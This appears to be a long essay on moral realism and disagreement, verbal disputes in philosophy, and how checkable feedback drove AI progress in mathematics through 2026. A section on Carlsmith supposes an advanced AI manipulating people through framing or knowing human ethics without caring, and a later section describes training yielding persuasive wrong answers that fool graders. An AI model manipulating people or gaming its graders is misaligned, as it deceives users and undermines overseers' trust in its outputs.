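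The existence of a fact is not enough reason to expect people to agree about it. There was an exact number of dinosaurs alive on any given day, but without surviving evidence, people could guess differently forever. An anti-realist who argues from moral disagreement therefore also needs the premise that people could find out the moral facts if there were any. David Wiggins stated this as the principle that, in favourable circumstances, people will come to agree on whatever is true.

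Moral realists can say that moral truths are entirely beyond our reach, but few want to. Russ Shafer-Landau, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls that a consistent position with "about zero appeal". A more attractive option is to claim that only some moral truths are objective, which is all that realism requires, as Enoch points out in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*. A realist could then hold that everybody can know that cruelty is wrong, but that the dispute over large populations of barely worthwhile lives has no answer, or none that anyone could discover.

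The view that disputed philosophical questions have no answers has a weakness. If a question had no answer, we would expect the most capable inquirers to notice and stop defending confident opinions about it. The questions philosophers dispute most fiercely are also not obviously so vague that they lack answers.

*An Alternative to Relativism* uses the name "convergentism" for the common-sense view that moral beliefs are true or false, that their truth is not relative to anybody, and that under ideal conditions we would all come to agree on it. The paper suggests that perhaps no amount of information or philosophical work would bring thoughtful people to agree on some questions, such as whether the death penalty would be wrong even if it deterred murder, or whether it is wrong to eat animals killed instantly and painlessly. It proposes keeping the idea of moral truth but giving up the expectation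 of agreement.

Realists who give up the claim that people would agree in ideal conditions need another way to explain how people mean the same thing by "right". *Normative realism*, which focuses on the philosopher Richard Boyd, examines whether they can. Boyd roughly holds that a moral word refers to the property that regulates how people use it, much as "water" refers to the liquid that people have been talking about all along. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested this by imagining a planet whose people use "right" to guide their conduct, as we do. In their example, those people's use of the word depends on whether an act fulfils certain duties, while ours depends on whether it maximises happiness. On Boyd's theory the two words refer to different properties, so when we call an act right and they deny it, both statements could be true. Yet most people would think that we and they disagree.

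### Agreement without moral truth

The opposite inference, from agreement to truth, is no safer. Bernard Williams conceded in 1985 that human beings might come to share an ethical outlook. But he thought that while scientists may agree because of how things are, agreement in ethics would have a different explanation. Patrick Hassan offers explanations of this kind in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. He grants Smith, for the sake of argument, that moral opinion has grown more uniform, and describes three ways moral argument can cause this without giving anyone better reasons for their views.

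A speaker may persuade by eloquence or good looks. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. People may also be afraid to stand out. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed participants a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. They first reported very different movements, but their reports became similar once they had to speak in front of a group. One side may also hold power over the other, as when a state occupies a people's land and deprives them of the means to sustain their own moral views.

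Hassan concludes that a trend toward agreement does not support moral realism on its own. Realists would also need historical evidence that people changed their moral opinions because of good arguments.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give further explanations for moral agreement in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether humanity would aim for the best possible future. People with very different values agree today on the importance of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Apparent moral progress is also suspect, because people today acquired their values from the process they are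 judging. Whatever direction history had taken, the people at the end of it would probably approve.

Agreement and disagreement can still count as evidence about moral realism, though how much depends on how easily agreement could arise without moral facts. Suppose someone thinks moral realism has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, there is a 60% chance that people will agree after long reflection. The table shows how agreement or disagreement should change that person's confidence in realism.

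| Chance of agreement if anti-realism is true | Probability of realism after agreement | Probability of realism after lasting disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% |

Each additional way for people to agree when there is no fact to find raises the figure in the first column and makes the outcome less informative. Anyone McGrath persuades should also lower the 60%, which makes lasting disagreement weaker evidence against realism.

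Agreement would be stronger evidence that there is a fact to find if it came from reasoners with little in common. Forethought contrasts convergence among humans with convergence among humans, aliens and AI systems. If species that had never met held the same moral views, common ancestry or a wish to fit in could not explain the agreement. Shared interests still might, because any creatures that live in groups do better if they keep promises and limit violence. AI systems trained on human writing would not be independent of us in this way.

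### Why the dispute over realism would remain

Reasoners far more capable than any human might or might not come to agree about which acts are right. Neither result alone would end the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists, because each side could explain both. If the reasoners agreed, realists would say they had found the truth, and Street's supporters would say they had started with similar values. If the reasoners stayed divided, anti-realists would say there was nothing to find, and realists would say that the truth is hard to discover or that some of the reasoners had missed it.

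The argument from disagreement also applies to itself. The PhilPapers surveys showed that philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. If lasting disagreement among able people showed that a question had no true answer, then the question of whether anti-realism is true would have no true answer either. A milder version of the argument, on which disagreement only makes our moral beliefs unjustified, has a similar problem, because it relies on a principle about when beliefs are justified, and philosophers disagree about those principles too.

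Anti-realists need some way to confine the argument from disagreement to ethics. One way is to argue, as John Mackie did, that scientists disagree because they lack evidence, whereas moral codes reflect ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Another way is to combine disagreement with other evidence, such as an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs that doesn't require any of them to be true.

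Greater reasoning ability might help explain why moral opinion has changed, because that is a question about causes. Historians with much better methods might find out whether slavery ended mainly because of arguments or because of economic and military pressure. But a moral realist could accept a complete history of moral opinion and still maintain that people had reached the truth by luck, so even the best evidence about causes would leave some room for dispute.

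### Whether reflection with AI would bring moral views together

Forethought's essay also discusses superhuman advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that the human brain is unsuited to philosophy and that our greatest philosophers barely manage it, like dogs walking on their hind legs. They expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human, and to remove many factual errors and many mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they were pointed out. They suggest that, with enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulated processes of reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

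They still doubt that most people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it. If moral realism is true, they argue, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct morality would probably strike most of them as strange or even alien. People might avoid learning it, or learn it and not want to follow it. If anti-realism is true, reflection leads each person toward values they would endorse, but there is no single set of values that different people's reflection leads to.

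They support the second half mainly by arguing that ethics contains many "free parameters", choices that neither the facts nor consistency determines. Two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, must still decide what happiness consists in, which experiences are best (including some that no one has ever had), and which kinds of brain or machine produce the most of them. People who also value beauty or knowledge would have to decide how to weigh these against happiness. People also differ in how they reflect, such as in how much weight they give to simple principles and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

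When there are many choices, even a small chance of disagreement on each can make agreement on all of them unlikely. If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent choices, they would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of agreeing on all of them. People with a similar upbringing would be more likely to agree on all twenty, because agreement on one choice would make agreement on the next more likely.

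A second argument compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions five degrees apart will be less than a metre from each other after ten metres, but almost nine miles from each other after a hundred miles. Humans may have taken only the first few steps of moral reflection so far. The argument assumes that the walkers have nothing to steer by. Two people heading for the same mountain would end up close together however far apart they started, and a realist who thinks moral truths are discoverable will say there is such a mountain. The comparison illustrates what anti-realism would lead to more than it supports anti-realism.

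The essay's standard of agreement is also far stricter than the one for resolving a philosophical dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a future could lose most of its possible value through small moral errors, so they require very detailed agreement. If everybody became a classical utilitarian, that would still fall far short of their standard. Philosophers would regard it as a major convergence, since it would end the argument between utilitarians and Kantians even if nobody could agree on the best kind of happiness.

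The forum post *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement that might last. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, and that a world run by AI successors would be empty even if they had reflected deeply. Others think the best future would be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. The post allows that the two groups might compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in bargains than in agreement, such as one that gives the Milky Way to people with common-sense values and the other galaxies to utilitarians. Such a bargain could satisfy both groups, but it would not settle which was right.

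### Teaching a machine to do philosophy as humans do

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, asks what follows for AI if some philosophy depends on peculiarities of human beings. He focuses on the part of philosophy that extends our concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to such a case, but we may still want whoever does it to do it our way, even though we cannot describe our way precisely.

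Carlsmith thinks it plausible that all rational beings would converge on similar methods in science and mathematics, but not in ethics. Teaching a machine to do philosophy might then be more like raising a child in a culture than like teaching physics. He leaves open that the human way of doing philosophy is also the correct one. He adds that humans may also differ from one another in how they reflect, so someone would have to decide whose way to teach.

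He thinks an AI system would need both the capability to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability largely by default, since a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual task will surpass them at this one, although it may do so later than we would like. The disposition worries him more, because a superintelligent system might know exactly how humans would extend their idea of honesty to a new situation and not care.

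His main example is manipulation. A highly capable machine could predict that a person will approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It cannot avoid the problem by asking which description is fair, because the answer also depends on how it words the question. It would have to apply the human idea of manipulation to cases that no human has faced, and want to apply it as humans would.

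If developers taught a system the human way of doing ethics and it then reached conclusions that people accept after reflection, this would show that the teaching had worked, but not that the conclusions were true independently of human attitudes. Carlsmith also proposes that researchers observe what AI systems do when allowed to reflect on their own ethical views, and even change themselves, in a safely contained setting. Systems that began with very different values would be the most informative, although any agreement would still be hard to interpret because they were all trained on human writing.

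### Consciousness

Anti-realism is harder to accept about consciousness. Whether a patient under anaesthetic feels the surgeon's knife does not seem to depend on anyone's attitudes. If two reasoners with all the relevant evidence disagreed about it, at least one would be wrong, even if they had different values. So if much more capable reasoners remained divided about consciousness, the more likely causes would be missing evidence, different prior probabilities or limits in their concepts.

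Some questions about consciousness may have no answer. If the word "conscious" is vague, as "bald" is, there could be a definite fact that you are conscious and no fact about whether a snail is. More capable reasoners might then prove that the question about the snail has no answer, and agree on that. Carlsmith suggests in a note that the lessons of anti-realism extend beyond ethics. He thinks that when our scientific picture of the world changes, whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on whether we are inclined to keep using it.

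He finds some comfort in the thought that less may be at stake in such borderline cases. Even if we value life, we may not care much whether a computer program that copies itself counts as alive. It is harder not to care whether a snail suffers, because most people think animal suffering matters a great deal.

The dispute about happiness also involves consciousness. Two utilitarians might use a complete theory of consciousness to agree on which beings have which experiences, yet still disagree about whether a life of calm contentment is better than a shorter one full of rapture. A realist would say that one of them was mistaken, while an anti-realist would say that no fact remained to settle the disagreement.

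## Disputes that may be about words

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes a group of people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree while the squirrel moves round the trunk, so that they always face each other with the tree between them. James told the group that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". The man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never beside or behind it, so in another sense he does not. Once they make this distinction, James wrote, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute".

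The people in the story disagree about whether the man circled the squirrel, but they agree about where both were at every moment. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on who is having it. Two people who agreed that the man had circled some animal could argue over the same sentence, "The man circled the squirrel", because one of them thought the animal was a mouse, and they would be disagreeing about a fact.

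### Barring the word

Chalmers proposes a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Bar the suspect word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Ask the parties to find a sentence in the remaining words that they still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, they should argue about that instead, and repeat the test if the new sentence contains another suspect word. If they find none, the original dispute was probably verbal.

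People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his former wife with a knife. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, so they have little to argue about except how astronomers should use the word "planet".

People can apply the test without defining the barred word. The narrator of *Moby Dick* insists that a whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus, who classed whales apart from fish, need not disagree about any feature of whales, even if neither could define "fish".

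### Free will without the word "free"

Suppose a compatibilist defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and an incompatibilist defines it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would bar the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. The two philosophers can then agree that if earlier causes fix every choice, people often have freedom₁ but never freedom₂.

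The next step is to look for something they still disagree about, and moral responsibility is the obvious candidate. As a neutral starting point, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines free will as the control over one's conduct that moral responsibility requires. But "responsible" may also have more than one sense. Holding people responsible may mean blaming them because blame improves behaviour, or because they deserve it simply for what they did, whether or not it does any good. Philosophers call this second kind of deserving basic desert.

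The table gives the opinions of three imaginary philosophers about a world in which earlier causes fix every choice. Ruth and Tom are compatibilists, and Nadia is an incompatibilist.

| Claim about that world | Ruth | Tom | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often do what they want (freedom₁) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People are the ultimate origin of their choices (freedom₂) | No | No | No |
| It makes sense to blame wrongdoers when this improves behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
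| Some wrongdoers deserve blame simply for what they did | Yes | No | No |
| Some people act freely | Yes | Yes | No |

Tom and Nadia disagree only in the last row, which contains the barred word, so their dispute is verbal. Ruth and Nadia also disagree about desert, and that disagreement remains when the word is barred. Chalmers suggests that the compatibilist J. J. C. Smart and the incompatibilist Derk Pereboom may also have had a verbal dispute, while P. F. Strawson and his son Galen may really have disagreed about responsibility.

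Ruth and Tom disagree about desert, but a survey only about free will would count them as agreeing. Suppose that 60% of philosophers are compatibilists, that a third of these think as Tom does, and that all incompatibilists think as Nadia does. Then only 40% of philosophers believe that anyone could deserve blame in a world of fixed choices. Philosophers might therefore come to agree more about the sentence "people have free will" without agreeing more about anything else.

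*The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* argues that the debate can persist without the question of desert. Van Inwagen, for example, has argued that if the past and the laws of nature fix what we do, we could do otherwise only if we could change the past or the laws, which we cannot. This dispute may be about the word "could". A compatibilist may mean that people would have acted differently if they had chosen to, and an incompatibilist that they might have acted differently with exactly the same past and laws. Some philosophers would stop arguing once they saw this. Others think there is a single question about what a person could have done, and Chalmers allows that van Inwagen's "could" may express a concept that no simpler words can replace. *No Easy Compatibilism* continues the argument, maintaining that three recent defences of compatibilism each implicitly give up the fixity of the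 past or of the laws.

Balaguer, in *Free will as an open scientific problem*, recommends that anyone who wants to know what human decisions are like should forget the everyday term "free will", define terms such as "Humean freedom" and "L-freedom", and investigate directly. Whether people have the kind of freedom that requires undetermined choices is then partly a question about how brains work, and more evidence might answer it.

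### Doubts about the verbal diagnosis

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that when a controversy has long gone unresolved, we may presume that the disputants mean different things by the same terms. He applied this to free will and expected definitions to end the argument. *Why the Free Will Debate Never Ends*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that philosophers disagreed as widely as ever when P. F. Strawson took up the problem two hundred years later. If the whole dispute had been like the one about the squirrel, Hume's clarification should have narrowed it. Either the dispute was never wholly verbal, or something besides confusion keeps people arguing.

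In *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, May (2014) rejects the view that the dispute over free will is merely verbal. He finds it uncharitable to suppose that philosophers have made such a simple mistake. He also thinks we should assume that a word has one meaning until we have better evidence for a second than that it would make a philosophical problem go away.

In his view, people have one concept of free will, and two things guide how they apply it. These are liberty, which is having real options, and ensurance, which is control, meaning that what people do depends in the right way on their own minds and surroundings. People readily say that someone acts freely if both are present, and deny it if both are absent. They become confused when only one is present, which rarely happens outside philosophical examples. Incompatibilists then stress the lack of options, and compatibilists stress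 the control.

Experiments partly fit this picture. May describes a study in which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Asked in general terms, the vast majority said that nobody there could be fully morally responsible, but when the researchers described a man in that universe who kills his family to be with his secretary, people overwhelmingly held him responsible. May reports that his own studies also found the pattern he predicted, but he grants that nobody is certain what produces these conflicting judgements.

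If May is right, distinguishing two senses of "free" will not end the dispute, because each person is drawn both ways. But he also suggests that the rules for applying the concept may not determine an answer when only one factor is present. A more capable reasoner who proved this would still resolve the question by showing that it has no answer.

### What abler reasoners could do with the test

James needed only a few sentences to distinguish two senses of "going round", so greater ability would help mostly because there is so much of this work to do. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are a problem in the literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", and that philosophers recognise them too rarely. He once gave a talk called "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", a number equal to 2¹⁶, or the number of definitions that sixteen independent yes-or-no choices would produce.

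A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and not for another, so a thorough review would have to compare philosophers in pairs. Five hundred authors make 124,750 pairs. One person working 2,000 hours a year and spending an hour on each pair would need about 62 years. Grouping the authors by the definition they use would save much of this time, but the cases of Tom and Ruth show that a reviewer would also have to know what each author thinks about desert. A fast machine, or many machines working in parallel, could read everything the authors wrote and compare every pair.

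Speed alone would not quite be enough, because Chalmers says his test is not a mechanical procedure. Whoever applies it must judge whether the sentence still in dispute is free of verbal confusion, and must often guess what authors would have said in words they never used. A reasoner that understood the authors better would guess better. It could check some of its guesses by asking two living opponents whether they both accept all the reworded claims.

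If the test showed that a dispute was verbal, neither side would have won. One possible example is the dispute over whether the standard for using "know" varies with context. Chalmers imagines one philosopher who thinks the word sometimes refers to a modest state that people are often in, and sometimes to a very demanding one that they are never in. A second thinks it always refers to the modest state, and a third thinks it always refers to the demanding one. The second will say that people know a great deal and the third that nobody knows anything, yet all three may agree about which state people are in. In that case, they would learn from the reasoner only that they had agreed all along, unless they also disagreed about which state is worth having.

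### Why people might go on arguing

Some people would say they still disagree about whether free will really is freedom₁ or freedom₂. Chalmers replies that if they agree about everything else concerning the two abilities, including their value, they can only be asking which one the word or our ordinary concept picks out, which linguists and psychologists can investigate. He compares this to asking for the exact position of a particle. Both questions are normally pointless, but if an asteroid's path depended on the particle, we would need to know its position. Similarly, if somebody offered a prize for the right answer about free will, we could win it by finding out how people use the word.

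Other people might keep arguing because they care how others use the word. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which each speaker promotes a way of using a word by using it that way. They imagine two cooks who have tasted the same chili. One says it is spicy and the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but the word matters because they will probably not add more spice if they both call it spicy. In a real example, callers to a sports programme argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They all knew how fast he had run, but they disagreed about whether "athlete" should cover horses, perhaps because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of praise.

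The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once counted an act as torture only if it caused pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. Two officials could disagree about whether waterboarding is torture and both be right by their own definitions. They would still have good reason to argue, because the definition a government adopts affects how it treats prisoners.

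"Free will" may work the same way. Chalmers observes that someone who finds the term useful for judging actions might want it to mean freedom₁, so that we can say people have free will. Someone who thinks the term supports retributive punishment might want it to mean freedom₂, so that we can deny that they do. A more capable reasoner could predict how each usage would affect courts and prisons. Both people could accept those predictions and still disagree about whether retributive punishment is wrong, and so about which usage to adopt.

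Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. It does seem possible to disagree about values without caring about words. Plunkett and Sundell can partly accommodate this. They discuss Horgan and Timmons's imaginary planet, whose people apply "right" to different acts than we do. They write that even before the two peoples meet, each has a view about which concept should guide people's lives, and these views conflict. But this description uses the word "should", and Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that such basic words may be the hardest for their account.

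### Where simpler words run out

Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. If we bar "right", they can still disagree about which acts people ought to do. If we bar "ought" and every other moral word, they may be unable to state any disagreement. By the usual test, their dispute would then be verbal. Chalmers thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because they may only have run out of words to state their disagreement. In a language whose only adjective was "tall", nobody could explain a dispute about height after giving up that word, but people could still be wrong about who was tall.

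He calls a concept bedrock if people can have a real disagreement involving it that can't be explained in more basic words. "Conscious" is another candidate. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious can switch to asking whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are the same question in other words. They might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree. "Exist" may be a third, as when one philosopher says that only particles exist and another says that tables made of particles exist too.

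Few words give rise to bedrock disputes, which are substantive but can't be stated without the disputed word. If two people agree on every other fact about a vehicle but disagree about whether it is a car, it is hard to believe that they have missed some deeper fact. Verbal and bedrock disputes are hard to tell apart because, in both, the parties have nothing left to say once we bar the disputed word. Chalmers knows no foolproof way to distinguish them. A concept is more likely to be bedrock if philosophers keep using it to explain other concepts but fail to explain it in turn, though they may just not have found the right explanation yet.

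Philosophers disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argues that once we know what a creature can discriminate and report, and how its mind works, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers thinks a further question remains. Some anti-realists about ethics say that people who agree on all the non-moral facts but disagree about morality have only a verbal dispute, because they have different people's preferences in mind. Others think such disputes are real. It is also possible that no concept is more basic than the rest, so that we can explain "see" in terms of "conscious" or the reverse, and stop wherever we like. Chalmers prefers the view that some concepts are more basic, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for it.

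Chalmers thinks that if reasoners applied the test everywhere, they would be left with disputes that involve bedrock concepts and disputes about which concepts are bedrock. He regards both kinds as no easier than any other dispute in philosophy. The remaining disputes would include how mind relates to body and what makes acts right.

### Carnap, Hirsch and the dispute about disputes

According to Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to dissolve the mind–body problem and the problem of the external world as verbal disputes in the last part of his *Aufbau*, and later tried to do the same for questions about what exists. Carnap wanted to define other expressions in terms of a fixed stock of basic ones. Opponents could then compare their definitions, and if these differed, they might be disagreeing only over words. Chalmers thinks that fewer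 disputes are merely verbal than Carnap did, and that many words have no such definitions. If Carnap was right, though, a reasoner patient enough to write the definitions could dissolve several of the big questions.

Eli Hirsch defends a similar view about many disputes over what exists. As Chalmers explains it, Hirsch recommends interpreting people charitably, without attributing certain kinds of mistake to them. One community might say that only particles exist, while another says that tables exist too. If both are thoughtful and well informed about physics, it would be uncharitable to suppose that either has overlooked something so simple. Hirsch concludes that they mean different things by "exist", and that each speaks the truth in its own language.

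Theodore Sider replies that these disputes are about what exists in one especially fundamental sense of the word. If both communities use "exist" in that sense, at least one of them is mistaken, however thoughtful its members are. Chalmers makes a parallel point about consciousness. People who think only humans are conscious and people who think flies are conscious may share one concept and disagree about flies, even though charity would suggest that they mean different things. He concludes that charity is a poor guide to the meaning of bedrock words, so anyone who uses it against Sider must first show that "exist" is not one of them.

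The participants' own descriptions of their dispute do not settle this either. Philosophers who argue about tables usually insist that they are not arguing about words, but Plunkett and Sundell note that ordinary speakers have many mistaken intuitions about language, and philosophers may have some too.

Barring the word "verbal" would not help either. Chalmers jokes that if an opponent objects to the term, he could call such disputes "schmerbal" instead. Hirsch and Sider could give up the word and still disagree about whether the two communities would have anything left to dispute once they had agreed on what each meant by "exist". To conclude that nothing would be left, a more capable reasoner would need a premise about how such words get their meaning, and Sider could reject that premise.

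## Answers that cannot be checked

If two people disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, one of them will find out within a day that she was wrong. Hirsch and Sider could disagree for life about whether a dispute over tables is verbal, and no event would show which of them was mistaken. Most of the big philosophical questions are like this. Philosophers do get some feedback that is independent of their own judgement, such as when a logician shows that an argument is invalid, but they hardly ever get such feedback on whether a conclusion is true.

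If philosophy is held back by a lack of checkable answers, more capable reasoners should advance quickly on questions whose answers can be checked and much more slowly on the big questions. Mathematics is the natural comparison, because mathematicians also work mainly by thinking and AI systems made remarkable progress in it during 2026.

### How feedback builds skill

A chess player who adopts a bad opening loses games with it and gives it up. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions, but in 2009 they agreed that the answer depends on two conditions. The subject must be regular enough for people to learn its patterns, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions, while people who forecast politics decades ahead do not.

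Philosophers become good at arguing carefully and anticipating replies because referees reject their papers and audiences raise objections. But the referees have no better access to the answer than the author does. If a whole school shares a false premise, its members will praise work that relies on it.

AI training has the same weakness. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, so on free will it learns how compatibilists and incompatibilists write. In a later stage, called post-training, people or programs rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to give more answers like the ones that rated well. On free will, those ratings can only reflect how convincing an answer seems.

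In mathematics, a program can rate the answers. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* explained in July 2025 that companies had translated large numbers of problems into Lean and let a system learn from its successes and failures, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. Newer systems are language models that write Lean themselves, which lets them check each step as they go.

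A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the rating matters. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly one time in ten, and developers keep only the answers that a grader approves. The odds that a kept answer is right are then

odds before × (share of right answers approved / share of wrong answers approved)

| Grader | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Kept answers that are right |
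|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judge with some skill | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| Judge who cannot tell | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Judge who shares a popular mistake | 40% | 60% | 7% |

The judge with some skill doubles the odds of a right answer in each round of training. If that judge's errors were independent from round to round, ten rounds would raise the share of right answers to 99%. But an argument that fools a judge once will probably fool the same judge again, so training will increasingly produce the wrong answers that this judge likes.

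### Whether this only relabels the problem

Chalmers objects to a similar diagnosis, that philosophical disputes persist because philosophy is distant from data. He points out that physicists and mathematicians also work far from direct observation. Someone might reply that mathematicians have data in their axioms and their intuitions about numbers, but Chalmers then asks why philosophers have no comparable data to settle their questions. He thinks the diagnosis tends to relabel the problem instead of solving it.

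However, a field can get feedback on its answers without being close to data. A theorem about infinite sets is as far from observation as anything in philosophy, but competent readers can check its proof for flaws. A geologist's theory about an ancient extinction concerns events nobody saw, but newly excavated rock may contradict it.

Mathematics also has questions that lack this kind of feedback. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Set theorists still argue, much as philosophers do, about whether to adopt new axioms that would settle it, and some think the question has no answer. The same people, with the same ability, agree roughly as far as proof extends, which is some evidence that feedback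 matters.

Part of Chalmers's doubt remains. The big questions usually depend on which premises are true, and nobody can check that. This describes the difficulty more precisely, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians found axioms that nearly all of them accept and philosophers did not.

### AI in mathematics through 2026

In February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Scientific American, the round exposed AI's limitations. The magazine reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that within a few months, the best public models had begun to give valid proofs of minor theorems that working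 mathematicians could use.

Larger results followed. On 20 May, an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs in Lean that its staff had helped to write. A file in that release gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI programs had reviewed the work but human referees had not yet.

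Scores on tests with checkable answers rose just as fast. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the news outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

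The same month, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions can break down, with a version in the proof assistant Lean. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

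On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the version of ChatGPT it sells to heavy users. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had broken an argument and affected the other two. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the company also revised fourteen others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those seventeen are about 2% of the total, but nobody knows how many errors remain, since reviewing hundreds of papers takes far longer than producing them.

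OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a thin needle needs to turn round, from three dimensions to any number. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company had published the model's output for both results so that experts could start working out what it means.

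The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part, and gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

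Other parts of the same material remain unverified, including claims about the theory of quarks and about a theory that OpenAI described as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted account of the known particles. On 25 November, the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of these parts were highly incomplete and that the second theory has nothing to do with the Standard Model.

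Some problems are hard even when their answers can be checked. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in the Mint article that ten people like Balaban might have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the part about massless particles and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

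### What a proof checker does and does not settle

A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* will not trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, but trusts proof assistants such as Lean, which use no AI and give everyone the same result.

A program that checks proofs lets people verify the work of reasoners far more capable than themselves. Five physicists could rely on a proof they did not fully understand, because the program had confirmed each step. Developers can run the same check millions of times in training, and a system cannot get a bad step accepted by being persuasive.

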